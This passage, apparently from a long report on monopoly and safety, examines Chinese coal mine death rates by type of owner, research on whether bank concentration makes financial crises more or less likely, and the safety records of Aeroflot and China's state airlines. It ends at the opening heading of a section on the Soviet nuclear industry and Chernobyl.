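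Closing small mines cannot account for most of this fall. If the large state mines had taken over the whole industry in 2005 and kept their own death rate, the national rate would have dropped from 2.7 to about 1.0. The actual rate later fell to less than a twentieth of that, so large mines must themselves have become far safer. Wright (2021), in *The Political Economy of China's Dramatically Improved Coal Safety Record*, points to economic development, changes in the labour market and the industry's better finances as causes. Richer miners can refuse the most dangerous jobs, and profitable mines can afford machines that keep people away from the coal face.

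Regulation changed too. The coal ministry was responsible for both raising output and preventing accidents until a separate agency took over safety in 2001. From 2004 the central government gave each province a yearly ceiling on deaths and made coal companies set aside money for safety. Shanxi's mergers took place during these changes, so crediting them with the province's improvement would require comparing Shanxi with similar provinces that left their small mines alone.

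### What else differed between the owners

The table gives a reason not to credit state ownership for the lower death rate in large state mines. Local state mines also belonged to the government, yet their death rate was more than three times that of the large state mines in the mid-1990s and twice as high in 2005. The local mines were smaller, poorer and less mechanised.

Mechanisation also makes deaths per tonne a poor guide to the danger each miner faces. China Labour Bulletin, a labour rights group in Hong Kong, cites Chinese state media reports that deaths per tonne were 100 times the American level in the early 2000s, while the average Chinese miner produced only 2.2 per cent as much coal as an American one. On these figures, a Chinese miner was only about 2.2 times as likely to die in a given year. The same correction would narrow the gap between the classes of Chinese mine. If a state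 miner produced 600 tonnes a year and a village miner 200, the 2005 rates would mean 0.6 deaths per thousand state miners and 1.1 per thousand village miners, so village mines would still be more dangerous, but less than twice as dangerous.

Geology probably made state mines safer in some ways and more dangerous in others. The state took the thick seams that suit machines and left thin or awkward ones to villages, but many of the old state mines were deep, and deep seams tend to release more gas. The effect of training is harder to separate from that of ownership. Village mines relied on migrants from poor farming areas, who often left after a few months, so operators had little reason to train them.

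Official death counts are also incomplete. The official count for 2003 was 6,702, but China Labour Bulletin cites an unofficial claim, from a Chinese government source, of at least 20,000 deaths a year. If village mines hid more of their deaths than state mines, as seems likely, the true gap was wider than the official one. Large companies also hid deaths. When China tightened its disclosure rules in 2008, the share of listed companies in dangerous industries that reported at least one death rose eightfold in a single year, according to *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015). Even so, Wright considers it almost impossible that underreporting hid a failure to improve. A few deaths are easy to hide, but a fall from thousands to hundreds would require concealment on a huge and growing scale.

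### When provinces ran the state mines

Jia and Nie (2011), in *Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths*, studied only large state mines, which removes many of the differences between owners. In March 1998 the central government handed control of these mines to the provinces. In February 2001 it set up a national agency and took back safety supervision. Jia and Nie compared provincial death rates in 1998–2000 with those in 1995–97 and 2001–05, and found that the rates rose sharply while the provinces were in charge.

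Their explanation is collusion between officials and managers. In their model, a mine can produce coal safely or use a cheaper, dangerous method that needs the local government's permission. The local government receives a share of the tax on the coal and perhaps a bribe, but risks punishment if an accident is exposed. Collusion becomes more attractive when the province is given more power and revenue, and less attractive when exposure is more likely. Jia and Nie also found lower death rates where more newspapers were published per person, though they call this evidence very preliminary.

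As with airline deregulation, the whole country changed its rules at once, so the rise may have had another cause, such as the coal slump of the late 1990s. Jia and Nie therefore collected career data on all 71 vice-governors responsible for safety. They reasoned that an official working in his home province could more easily make secret deals with people he had long known. During the three years of provincial control, death rates were about twice as high in provinces with a native vice-governor as in other provinces. The gap did not exist before the reform, and the government does not seem to have sent natives to provinces that were already more dangerous.

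This is better evidence than a national trend, though it still depends on the assumption that native officials differed only in how easily they could collude. Jia and Nie's 2017 journal version describes the link between decentralisation and death rates as a correlation. The mines' death rates changed a good deal even though they were state enterprises throughout, which matters for the comparison of owners.

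### Companies with friends in government

Fisman and Wang studied political ties at 276 listed companies in mining, chemicals, metals and construction from 2008 to 2013. These companies had 1,332 deaths in 1,475 firm-years (one firm observed for one year). Fisman and Wang called a company connected if one of its top executives had been a mayor or vice-mayor in its home city, or an official of at least that rank in a provincial or the central government. Connected companies had 0.084 deaths a year per 1,000 employees, and the others had 0.024. After Fisman and Wang allowed for other differences, the connected companies' rate was still two to three times as high.

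A dangerous company might hire former officials because it expects trouble with inspectors, which would produce the same pattern even if the officials caused no deaths. To reduce this problem, Fisman and Wang also followed the same firms as connected executives arrived and left, and the relationship held. The press reported fewer major safety violations at connected firms than at others, but only in years without a fatal accident. This fits the idea that connections keep inspectors away until somebody dies, a mild form of regulatory capture.

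The death rate at connected companies fell in provinces that passed "no safety, no promotion" rules, which blocked the promotion of officials who missed their safety targets. Twenty of the 31 provinces had such rules by mid-2014. Fisman and Wang treat this result as suggestive because provinces chose when to adopt the rules, and coal provinces were more likely to adopt them.

Connected companies tended to have more state ownership, but controlling for it did not change the results. The study is weaker evidence about coal, because only 25 of the firms were coal companies and the gap between connected and unconnected firms was smallest among them. Fisman and Wang suspect that coal companies, whose mines are often remote, hid more deaths.

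### Low death rates and large disasters

In February 2005 a gas explosion at the Sunjiawan mine in Liaoning province killed 214 people. CECC's *Another Major Coal Mine Disaster Adds to China's Mine Death Toll* (2005), written days later by a US government commission on China, listed 209 dead and six missing. That November a coal dust explosion at the Dongfeng mine in Heilongjiang killed 171. Sunjiawan and Dongfeng were large state mines, as was Xinxing, also in Heilongjiang, where 108 people died in 2009. Jia and Nie report that managers at Xinxing had sent miners into an area without adequate gas drainage.

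Large mines can have such disasters despite a low average death rate because hundreds of people underground breathe the same air, while an explosion in a mine with 20 people underground can't kill 200. Suppose four large mines together produce 20 million tonnes a year, and 400 small mines together produce the same amount. At the 2005 rates, 20 people a year die in the large mines and 110 in the small ones. If half the deaths in the large mines come from explosions that kill 200 at a time, there is one such explosion every 20 years on average. Over 20 years, 400 people die in the large mines and 2,200 in the small ones, but only the large mines have a disaster that gets worldwide attention.

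The Sunjiawan and Dongfeng accidents account for almost two fifths of the deaths in large state mines in 2005. Without them, the death rate would have been about 0.6 instead of 1.0. Which record is worse depends on the purpose of the comparison. The average matters most to a miner choosing a job, but someone worried about rare accidents that kill hundreds would learn little from it and would want to know how often the large mines explode.

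### Liushenyu

Size does not guarantee safety either. On 22 May 2026 a gas explosion at the Liushenyu mine in Shanxi killed at least 82 people, more than a third of the number who died in all of China's coal mines in 2025. KNBA's *Deadliest coal mine explosion in China in years kills at least 82* (2026) gives the mine's approved capacity as 1.2 million tonnes a year, and Caixin's *Deadly Mine Blast Exposes Hidden Operations in China's Coal Sector* (2026) describes its owner as a private group with more than 4,000 employees. The safety agency had listed the mine as disaster-prone in 2024 because of its gas.

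Chen and Woo of Reuters describe concealed tunnels and two sets of plans, one of which matched the real workings. Caixin's *China Mine Blast Exposes Illegal Labor, Untaxed Coal Trade* (2026) reports that 247 people were underground, while the mine's records listed 124, and that illegal production also goes on in state mines. In July the head of Shanxi's mine safety bureau came under investigation for corruption, but the authorities gave no details of his alleged offences, according to the Associated Press's *China investigates mine-safety official for corruption after deadly gas explosion* (2026).

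### Many producers, no monopoly

China's coal industry is still far from a monopoly. ChemNet's *China's 2025 Raw Coal Production Structure Announced* lists 15 companies that each produced more than 50 million tonnes in 2025. Together they mined 2.70 billion of the country's 4.83 billion tonnes, or 56 per cent. If they were all the same size, they would contribute about 210 points to the HHI. The true figure is higher because their sizes differ, but it is still well below 1,800. Buyers also imported 490 million tonnes of coal that year.

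Village mines were undercutting the large state mines on price in the 1990s, so the state mines' better safety record in that decade can't have come from a lack of competition. It may have come from capital, machinery, trained staff or closer supervision. In late 1998 the government began a campaign that closed many of the small mines competing with the state mines, which is the nearest thing to a test of protection. In Jia and Nie's data, deaths per tonne in the large state mines rose during the campaign. Low prices and provincial control could each explain the rise, so it doesn't show that protection made the mines more dangerous, but it also doesn't support the idea that removing competitors made them safer.

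## Bank concentration and financial crises across countries

Banking is the industry in which economists have tested most directly whether concentration makes disasters less likely. Most countries have their own banks and regulator, so researchers can compare dozens of separate markets. Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine (2007), in *Bank Concentration and Fragility*, studied 69 countries from 1980 to 1997 and counted 47 systemic crises, in which a large part of a country's banking system was in trouble at once. Some theories predict that concentration makes such crises less likely, and others predict the opposite.

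### Charter value

A bank needs a licence, or charter, to operate. Its charter value is what the owners can expect to earn from the bank in future years, which they lose if the bank fails. Without that threat they would have good reason to gamble, because most of the money a bank lends belongs to depositors, whom the government usually insures. The owners keep the profit if a gamble succeeds, and the insurer pays most of the loss if it fails.

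Suppose a bank can earn 3 million dollars this year from safe loans. Risky loans would earn 8 million if the bank survived, but have a one in ten chance of ruining it. The risky loans would earn the owners 7.2 million on average, 4.2 million more than the safe ones. If the bank's charter is worth 50 million, the risk of losing it costs the owners 5 million on average, so they choose the safe loans. If competition reduces the charter's value to 30 million, the risk costs only 3 million, so they choose the risky ones.

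The concentration-stability view holds that countries with a few large banks have fewer crises. Its supporters argue that higher profits cushion a bank against losses, that large banks spread their loans more widely, and that supervisors can watch a few banks more easily than many. Franklin Allen and Douglas Gale modeled banks competing for deposits and showed that each bank takes more risk as the number of rivals grows. But in another of their models, perfect competition is best for society even though it brings occasional crises.

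American deposit insurance worked well for most of fifty years, then ran into trouble in the early 1980s. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, argued that this happened because new competition had reduced banks' charter value. In data on 85 large banking companies from 1970 to 1986, those with more market power held more capital and paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, whose holders demand higher interest from riskier banks. But Keeley inferred market power from a company's stock market value relative to its assets, which also falls when investors learn that a bank has made bad loans. Some of the low charter values may therefore have resulted from risk.

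### Expensive loans

The concentration-fragility view focuses on how banks' borrowers behave. In *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, Boyd and de Nicoló (2005) argued that banks with market power charge more for loans, and that borrowers who owe more take bigger risks.

Suppose a company borrows 100,000 dollars. It can choose a safe project that will return 120,000, or a risky one that returns 123,000 four times out of five and otherwise nothing. At 5 per cent interest it owes 105,000, so it gains 15,000 from the safe project and 14,400 on average from the risky one. At 10 per cent it gains 10,000 from the safe project and 10,400 on average from the risky one, so the higher interest rate leads it to choose the risky project and makes the bank's loan more dangerous.

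David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo (2010) showed how both views can be right. In Boyd and de Nicoló's model, all of a bank's borrowers succeed or fail together, so the interest from good loans never helps to cover the bad ones. If borrowers instead default partly independently, a higher interest rate causes more defaults but also lets the bank absorb more of them. In the invented example below, a bank lends only depositors' money, pays them 2 per cent and recovers half of each loan that goes bad.

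| | Many banks | A few banks | One bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rate on loans | 4% | 7% | 12% |
| Loans that default in an average year | 2% | 3% | 10% |
| Defaults the bank can absorb | 3.7% | 8.8% | 16.1% |

A monopoly bank can survive a year with 1.6 times the usual defaults, one of a few banks can survive 2.9 times, and one of many banks can survive 1.9 times. The probability of failure is therefore U-shaped as the number of banks grows. It falls as the first rivals join a monopolist, because loans become cheaper and borrowers more careful, and rises again once competition has used up the banks' margins. If banking works this way, a study of fairly concentrated countries and a study of fairly competitive ones could reach opposite conclusions and both be correct.

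### A test on 69 countries

Beck and colleagues measured concentration as the share of a country's bank assets held by its three largest banks. This share averaged 72 per cent and ranged from 19 per cent in the United States to 100 per cent in seven countries, six of them in Africa. They estimated the probability that a crisis would begin in a given country and year, controlling for economic growth, inflation, interest rates, earlier credit growth and other conditions.

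More concentrated banking systems had fewer crises. An increase in concentration of one standard deviation, or 21 percentage points, went with a fall of about one percentage point in the yearly probability of a crisis, which averaged 4 per cent. The estimates imply that such an increase cuts the odds of a crisis by about a third, but they are imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 8 to 52 per cent. The four least concentrated countries (the United States, Japan, South Korea and Italy) all had a crisis. But so did Sweden, Finland and Norway, where the three largest banks held 85 per cent or more, while France and Germany, with less than 50 per cent, had none.

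The result held when Beck and colleagues left out small countries, sub-Saharan Africa or the richest economies, and when they used concentration in 1988 to predict only later crises. They also looked for the kind of curve that Martinez-Miera and Repullo predict and found none. But the link disappeared when they controlled for the size of the economy. They suggest that concentration is a proxy for large banks with well-spread loans, since the link also weakened when they controlled for average bank size. However, the most concentrated systems in the sample were mostly in small economies and the least concentrated in large ones, and small and large economies differ in many ways besides their banks.

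There was little support for the idea that concentration helps because supervisors find a few banks easier to watch. If that were the explanation, controlling for the number of banks should have weakened the link between concentration and crises, but it did not. Countries with stronger supervisors or stricter capital rules had no fewer crises. State ownership of banks was associated with somewhat more crises, although this result was significant only at the 10 per cent level.

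### Concentration and competition are not opposites

The same study also found fewer crises in countries that were more open to competition, as measured by the share of applications to open banks that they rejected. It estimated that the odds of a crisis were about 2.6 times as high in a country that rejected half of all applications as in one that rejected none. This result rests on only 21 crises and on rules that the researchers recorded in 1999, after the crises had happened. Beck and colleagues reply that the few countries that changed their rules after a crisis mostly relaxed them, which would make the link look weaker than it was.

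These two findings don't contradict each other, because concentration is not simply a lack of competition. A few banks may compete hard if new banks could enter the market. A country can also have low national concentration even though each of its banks is a local monopoly, as in the earlier example of regional electric utilities. American banking was like this for a long time because states restricted where banks could open branches. Competition can also cause concentration, when efficient banks grow and buy weaker ones.

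The H-statistic measures competition more directly, by how a bank's revenue responds when its costs, such as wages and interest on deposits, rise. If all costs rise by 10 per cent, banks in perfect competition have to pass on the whole increase in the long run, so revenue also rises by 10 per cent and H is 1. A monopolist's revenue falls or stays the same, so H is zero or negative.

Schaeck, Cihak and Wolfe, in *Are competitive banking systems more stable?* (2009), used this measure for 45 countries. More competitive systems had fewer crises and went longer before having one. More concentrated systems had more crises, the opposite of what Beck and colleagues found.

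Bandaranayake, Das and Reed (2020), in *Are Competitive Banking Systems Really More Stable?*, reproduced the competition result exactly with the original data. But when they downloaded the same variables for the same countries and years again, after the data suppliers had revised their figures, the effect of competition was small and no longer significant at the 5 per cent level. It stayed insignificant when they extended the period to 2011. Because the finding depends on the version of the data used, it is a weak basis for policy. However, the replication did not reverse the result, and it casts doubt only on the effect of competition, not that of concentration.

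### Changes in the law

Countries differ in too many ways for cross-country comparisons to isolate the effect of competition, so some researchers have studied legal changes that made it easier to open or expand banks. American states lifted their branching restrictions at different times, so researchers can compare changes over time in states that had lifted them with changes in states that had not. Beck and colleagues cite three studies of this reform, with conflicting results. Keeley concluded that it made large banks riskier. Jith Jayaratne and Philip Strahan found that banks' loan losses fell, while Astrid Dick found that banks set aside more money for bad loans. A law that lets banks expand also lets them spread their loans over a wider area and take over badly run rivals, so its effect on risk does not come from competition alone.

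Mark Carlson, Sergio Correia and Stephan Luck found a cleaner test in nineteenth-century American law, which required a new national bank to have 50,000 dollars of capital in a town of up to 6,000 people and twice as much in a somewhat larger one. Towns just below and just above 6,000 people were much alike, but a new bank needed less capital in the smaller ones. Banks in those towns lent more, took more risk and were more likely to fail. The United States had no federal deposit insurance at the time, so competition seems to make banks riskier even without such insurance. But the study compares small-town banks, whose individual failures did not amount to a national crisis.

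### One bank or the whole system

Results also depend on whether a study measures failures of single banks or crises in the whole system. Suppose one country has three equal banks, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year, and another has thirty equal banks, each with a 2 per cent chance. A crisis occurs when banks with at least a third of the country's assets fail. If failures are independent, the first country has a crisis in about 3 per cent of years and the second almost never has one, although its banks are twice as likely to fail. If all the banks in a country fail together, perhaps because they all lent to the same property market, the figures are 1 and 2 per cent, and the concentrated system is safer. Estimating the risk of a crisis from a study of single banks therefore also requires knowing how likely the banks are to fail together.

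Researchers often measure a single bank's stability by its z-score, the number of standard deviations by which profits would have to fall below their average to wipe out the bank's capital. A bank with capital worth 8 per cent of its assets, average profits of 1 per cent of assets and a standard deviation of 1.5 per cent has a z-score of 6. IJtsma, Spierdijk and Shaffer (2017), in *The concentration–stability controversy in banking*, calculated the score for single banks and for whole countries across 25 European Union members from 1998 to 2014. Concentration could in theory affect the two levels differently, but they found no effect of any practical size at either.

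Boyd, De Nicolò and Al Jalal (2006), in *Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, attributed the mixed evidence partly to studies that measured either risk or competition well, but not both. Bandaranayake later used two other measures of competition on 61 countries that had crises between 1996 and 2017, in *How Does Bank Competition Affect Systemic Banking Crises?*, and found that the estimated effect of competition on crises changed with the statistical method. In 2016, Diana Zigraiova and Tomas Havranek collected 598 estimates from 31 studies. They found that the choice of measures systematically influenced the results, and that on average competition had little effect on stability.

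### Crises that make banks bigger

Recent work has also examined how crises affect concentration. Mouré (2024), in *Consolidation and Crisis in the US Banking Sector 1980-2022*, notes that the last two major American banking crises happened at very different levels of concentration, and that crises since the 1980s have left a handful of large banks with a much bigger share of the industry. He calls his findings tentative. Baron, Schularick and Zimmermann's *Survival of the Biggest* is a much larger study, covering more than 11,000 banks in 17 rich countries since 1870. It finds that a country's five largest banks typically gained market share in crises, because small banks more often failed or sold themselves to larger ones. Yet the largest banks had taken more risk beforehand and lost more of their shareholders' money. Their survival is therefore poor evidence that they were careful, especially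 if governments considered them too big to fail.

This pattern also complicates the cross-country tests. If a country's banks merge during a crisis and the next crisis is decades away, its banking system will be concentrated during the calm years in between, even if the mergers did nothing to prevent another crisis.

Policy advice goes further than this evidence supports. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, concludes that competition can support stability if regulators also limit the risks that banks take. It cites Schaeck and colleagues, whose result on competition had failed to replicate. Calice (2025), in *Navigating the Competition-Stability Nexus in Financial Services*, proposes that regulators adjust their rules to their financial system's position on a curve relating competition to stability. Regulators would need to know the shape of that curve, and the studies disagree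 about it.

### Canada and Credit Suisse

Supporters of the concentration-stability view often cite Canada, where six banks hold most of the banking assets. No Canadian bank failed in the Great Depression, while thousands of American banks did. None failed or needed the government to buy its shares in 2008, though the authorities lent to the banks and bought insured mortgages from them.

But Canada's banking system was much less concentrated than the average in Beck and colleagues' sample, with its three largest banks holding 58 per cent of assets. Michael Bordo, Angela Redish and Hugh Rockoff credit its record to large banks with branches nationwide, so that a local slump hurt only part of each bank, and to a single strong regulator. The government has also limited consolidation. In 1998 the finance minister blocked two mergers that would have turned four of the five largest banks into two.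 Canada's experience therefore supports having a small group of protected rivals, roughly the middle column of the table above, but offers no evidence about having a single bank.

Switzerland's banking system was more concentrated than Canada's, with a three-bank share of 77 per cent. By Beck and colleagues' estimate, that difference alone would make the yearly odds of a crisis about 30 per cent lower than in Canada. Yet the Swiss state had to rescue its largest bank, UBS, in 2008 and intervene at its second largest, Credit Suisse, in March 2023. Credit Suisse had lost about 5.5 billion dollars in 2021 when an American investment fund collapsed, and its customers withdrew some 110 billion francs in the last three months of 2022. The government arranged for UBS to buy it for 3 billion francs and promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses. UBS gave up that guarantee five months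 later without having used it.

Much of Credit Suisse's trouble came from investment banking abroad, where it had many competitors. Its strong position at home gave it a profitable business to lose, but it still took large risks elsewhere. National concentration figures are of little use for understanding a bank like this. Under the main definition that Beck and colleagues used, the episode might not count as a crisis, because they treated the failure of one large bank as a borderline case.

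The rescue left Switzerland with one global bank, UBS, whose balance sheet was about twice the country's annual output. If UBS got into trouble, no other Swiss bank would be large enough to buy it. In June 2025 the government proposed requiring UBS to hold up to $26 billion in additional capital.

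## State airlines: Aeroflot and the Civil Aviation Administration of China

Civil aviation offers two examples of one supplier serving a whole large country, which the coal and banking studies lack. Aeroflot was the only airline in the Soviet Union almost until the country broke up in 1991. The Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) was China's only airline until the 1980s. Both were state enterprises, and in both countries the same body ran the flights and made the rules.

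### Aeroflot's monopoly

According to *Breaking Up Aeroflot* (Dempsey 2022), Aeroflot carried every paying passenger in the Soviet Union, owned every civilian aeroplane and helicopter, and ran every airport and control tower. Its crews also sprayed crops, fought forest fires and flew children to school where there were no roads. At its height it had thousands of aircraft, hundreds of thousands of employees and over 100 million passengers a year, far more than any other airline. The Minister of Civil Aviation was effectively its head.

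The monopoly could make flying safer in some ways. When bad weather closed an airport, the state paid for the diversion, so pilots had little financial reason to risk a landing. Civil pilots trained for four years, while initial training in the West typically took a few months. But they needed the extra training because almost no Soviet airport had landing aids that met international standards. Aircraft factories served the military first, and little military technology reached civilian aircraft.

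### The Soviet accident record

Recorded Aeroflot crashes killed 1,143 people in the 1940s and 3,541 in the 1970s, when nine accidents killed more than 100 people each. Official death rates for 1981 to 1990 imply about 1,700 deaths on scheduled flights, if Aeroflot carried 100 million passengers a year. Over its whole history, the airline's crashes have killed about 8,200 people, roughly five times as many as any other airline's. But Aeroflot was about as big as all the large American airlines put together, so the total doesn't show how dangerous a flight was.

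The July 1991 issue of *Flight Safety Digest*, which also contains Duke's *Just What Are Flight Crew Errors?* (1991), published official Soviet accident rates alongside American and world figures. The figures cover scheduled passenger services on large aircraft. "Others" means the other members of the International Civil Aviation Organization, including the United States.

| | Fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours: USSR | US | Others | Deaths per million passengers: USSR | US | Others |
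|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971–75 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 4.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1976–80 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 3.2 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 1981–85 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 2.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 1986–90 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Aeroflot's rate of fatal accidents per hour was about two to three times that of American airlines, but by the 1980s it was below the average for the other countries. It fell by two thirds over the twenty years, while the American and world rates halved. On these figures, a state monopoly did not prevent steady improvement, though Aeroflot's rate never fell as low as that of the much more competitive American industry.

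In 1981–85 a Soviet passenger was almost three times as likely to die as a passenger elsewhere, although Soviet aircraft had fewer fatal accidents per flight hour. This was partly because a few Soviet crashes were very deadly. Two of them, at Omsk in 1984 and near Uchkuduk in 1985, killed 378 people, more than a quarter of the deaths that the official rate implies for those five years.

The fall in the death rate after 1985 overstates the improvement in safety, because the rate of fatal accidents barely changed. Fewer of the crashes involved the largest aircraft, and more people survived the crashes. The death rate fell from 2.4 per million in 1986 to 0.16 in 1987, but much of that change was luck, since no airline becomes fifteen times safer in a year.

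### What the totals include and what they hide

Soviet statistics counted flying that other countries leave out of their airline figures. FlightGlobal lists flying clubs, crop spraying, Arctic work, and aircraft that factories and other industries operated for themselves. According to official tables, Soviet civil aviation had 882 accidents in 1986–90, of which helicopters had 406, light aeroplanes 361 and large aeroplanes 115. Large aeroplanes accounted for 479 of the 778 deaths, though, so leaving out helicopters and light aeroplanes removes most of the accidents but fewer than half of the deaths.

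For decades the Soviet government seldom admitted a domestic crash unless foreigners were on board or the news had already got out. On 24 August 1981 an Aeroflot An-24 collided with an air force bomber over the Soviet Far East, killing 37 people and leaving one survivor, but Soviet newspapers did not report it at the time. Secrecy kept the public from learning that military and civil flights had come into conflict, though it did not cause the collision. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *Accident and Incident Investigation*, secrecy also kept safety experts from sharing data until the reforms of the late 1980s relaxed the rules.

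Dempsey calculates a Soviet rate of 2.2 deaths per million passengers for 1986–90, three times the official figure. That would mean at least 1,100 deaths, but the government counted only 778 in all civil flying. Either the official count still omits hundreds of deaths or Dempsey's figure is too high. He warns that his Soviet data may include accidents outside passenger service, but this cannot explain the gap, because the 778 deaths include those accidents too.

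By 1990 the Soviet government was at least reporting minor mishaps. The Flight Safety Foundation (1991) published a Soviet list of that year's accidents to turbine-powered aircraft, which includes aircraft that struck a lamppost and a parked vehicle while taxiing. Investigators blamed the crew for most of the accidents, sometimes along with air traffic controllers or ground staff, and blamed manufacturing defects for a few. The list doesn't mention pressure to meet the economic plan, but this is only weak evidence that such pressure did no harm, because the investigators worked for the government that set the plan.

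### After the break-up

When the Soviet Union collapsed, Aeroflot's regional divisions became separate airlines, and hundreds of new airlines bought old aircraft and began flying. Dempsey reports that more than 500 airlines started in Russia between 1990 and 1997, and that over 300 were usually operating at once. Of these, 71 carried 98 per cent of the traffic.

Flying became far more dangerous after the Soviet Union broke up. Russian Life's *Travel Notes* (1997) counts 1,462 deaths in the former Soviet states in 1992–96, up from 477 in the previous five years, although annual passengers fell from 119 million in 1987 to about 37.5 million in 1996. By Dempsey's figures, the chance of dying on a Russian commercial flight reached about one in 100,000 in 2001 and again in 2006, and did not fall below its late Soviet level until 2011–15. If the official Soviet figures are right, safety deteriorated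 even more than he estimates.

These events are some of the best evidence for monopoly. Airlines now had to pay for diversions themselves, and some crews tried to land in bad weather when they should have diverted. Dempsey cites a Russian study of 58 notable accidents between 1990 and 2010 in which crews flew working aircraft into the ground. In 34 of them, the pilots had broken minimum visibility rules. A 1993 study by the region's aviation safety body found that some airlines were pursuing revenue regardless of safety.

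But much else had changed besides the number of airlines. Incomes collapsed, maintenance bases ended up in foreign countries, and inspectors had to oversee hundreds of companies whose managers had never run a business. American airlines also gained many new competitors after 1978, but the same regulator still oversaw them and their accident rates kept falling.

State ownership did not prevent fatal crashes at what remained of Aeroflot either. In March 1994 one of its Airbus jets crashed in Siberia, killing all 75 people on board, after the captain let his 15-year-old son sit at the controls. In 2008 a subsidiary's Boeing 737 crashed at Perm with 88 people on board. The captain was drunk, and neither pilot had proper training on the aircraft.

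### One body as airline and regulator in China

China's early safety record is weak evidence about monopoly, because CAAC flew so little. According to Stretton's *Chinese Airline Industry Blossoms*, the airline had a small network and mostly obsolete Soviet aircraft in the 1970s, and only military, government and Communist Party officials could use it. According to Zhang's study of the industry's reform, traffic then grew by an average of 20.7 per cent a year between 1980 and 1994, 4.3 times the world average, which amounts to about a fourteenfold increase.

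In 1987 the government began to separate the airline from the regulator. CAAC's regional branches became state airlines, including Air China, China Eastern and China Southern, and provinces and cities founded others. For years, however, CAAC kept management control of the main airlines while also supervising their safety.

The new airlines grew faster than they could safely manage. The Los Angeles Times' *China's Aviation Agency Assailed on Safety* describes Chinese press reports from March 1993 that a few airlines had let pilots fly overtime to cope with a 30 per cent rise in passengers the year before. CAAC's own experts had found lax management, declining maintenance and poor air traffic control. China Economic Review's *Raising standards* reports four serious accidents and 276 deaths in a single year of the early 1990s. Pasztor (2007) wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that Chinese airlines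 were arguably the most dangerous in the world for much of that decade.

In China, as in Russia, new airlines appeared faster than trained pilots, managers and inspectors. But the Chinese airlines belonged to the state and their traffic was growing quickly, so neither private ownership nor a shrinking market can explain their accidents.

### Three groups and an independent regulator

In July 2000 CAAC called for the ten main state airlines to merge into three groups, headed by Air China, China Eastern and China Southern. Schrega, in *The Operational Impacts of Government Restructuring of the Airline Industry*, reports that the State Council, China's cabinet, ordered the mergers that November. The council also required CAAC to stop managing airlines, concentrate on safety and regulation, and dispose of its stakes in many airlines and in more than 120 airports. The new groups began operating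 in 2002. If ten equal airlines merged into three equal groups, the HHI would rise from 1,000 to 3,333, well above the American threshold for a highly concentrated market.

Safety improved quickly. The Marron Institute at New York University says the turnaround began in 2002 and attributes it to China's adoption of foreign rules. The US Federal Aviation Administration, Boeing and Airbus had recognised that China's airline industry needed serious reform to meet international standards. Pasztor credited foreign help and a determined regulator. He reported that by 2007 China's recent fatal accident rates were lower than those of the United States and Europe.

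The government still owned the three groups, so state ownership cannot explain why Chinese airlines were so dangerous in the 1990s and so safe a decade later. The large state coal mines also changed greatly under the same owner. The more likely causes are changes in the regulator's role and in the standards it enforced. ICAO describes a gradual separation of ownership, management and regulation that left CAAC an independent regulator. CAAC is independent only of the airlines, since it and their owner are both parts of the same government.

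The timing does not prove that the separation was responsible. It began in 1987, and fatal crashes continued until 2002. Its final step coincided with the mergers, so concentration may have contributed, for example by putting weaker airlines under the managers of stronger ones. Airlines were also replacing old aircraft. China had no comparison group that went through the mergers but kept the old regulator. The Chinese case therefore does not show whether three groups are safer than ten, but it does show that state airlines can become very safe without privatisation.

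Chinese airlines had only one fatal accident in the years just before their longest period without one, a Henan Airlines crash that killed 44 people in 2010, according to *China turned around its air safety record, but how safe is it?* They then flew about 100 million hours over more than eleven years without another. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with a true rate of up to about one fatal accident per 33 million hours. In 1986–90, American airlines had one per 2.5 million hours. Measuring only the gap between two crashes tends to understate the accident rate, but luck could not produce a gap this long at anything like the accident rates of the 1990s.

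### Flight 5735

The safe period ended on 21 March 2022, when China Eastern flight 5735, a Boeing 737-800 flying from Kunming to Guangzhou, dived into a hillside in the Guangxi region. All 132 people on board died.

Most of the public evidence about the cause comes from the United States. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) analysed the flight data recorder because an American company had built the aircraft, and it released its report on 1 May 2026 in response to a freedom of information request. According to AsiaOne's *US report China Eastern jet fuel supply was off* (2026), the fuel switches of both engines moved from "run" to "cutoff" at the same time while the jet was cruising at 29,000 feet. A pilot has to pull each switch up before it will move, so an accidental knock is very unlikely to have moved them. The engines slowed, and the aircraft went into a dive and a full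 roll.

Former investigators who have seen the data think someone in the cockpit acted deliberately. One of them, Jeff Guzzetti, told CNA's *US report into China Eastern crash suggests fuel cut, cockpit struggle* (2026) that the control wheel's back-and-forth movements looked like a struggle, though he did not consider this conclusive. Another analyst noted in Regan's *Flight data bolsters claim China Eastern plane was deliberately crashed in 2022* (2026) that nobody moved the switches back to restart the engines. The recorder lost power at 26,000 feet, so it did not capture the end of the flight.

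If a pilot crashed the aircraft on purpose, the accident is weak evidence about Chinese maintenance or training. The American airline statistics for 1980–90 left suicide and sabotage out of the accident rates for this reason. But an airline and its regulator share some responsibility for noticing a pilot in distress, and pilots in many countries hide mental illness because they fear losing their licences.

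China has not published a final report on the China Eastern crash, although international standards ask investigators to aim for one within about a year. In March 2026, CAAC gave no update on the anniversary of the crash for the second year running. According to The Straits Times' *Probe into fatal China Eastern plane crash* (2026), the authorities have cited national security. CAAC may be independent of China Eastern, but the same government owns the airline, regulates it and decides what the public learns about the crash. The cockpit voice recorder had a battery and kept recording after the flight data recorder stopped, but only the Chinese authorities can release the recording.

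## The Soviet nuclear industry and the Chernobyl accident

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine, in the worst accident in the history of nuclear power. The Soviet state owned, built, ran and inspected every reactor in the country, much as it did Aeroflot's aircraft. Chernobyl is therefore an obvious example to support the argument that monopolies neglect safety, but the industry's origins in secret weapons work, its production targets and the one-party state could also have contributed to the accident.

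### Who built, ran and inspected the reactors

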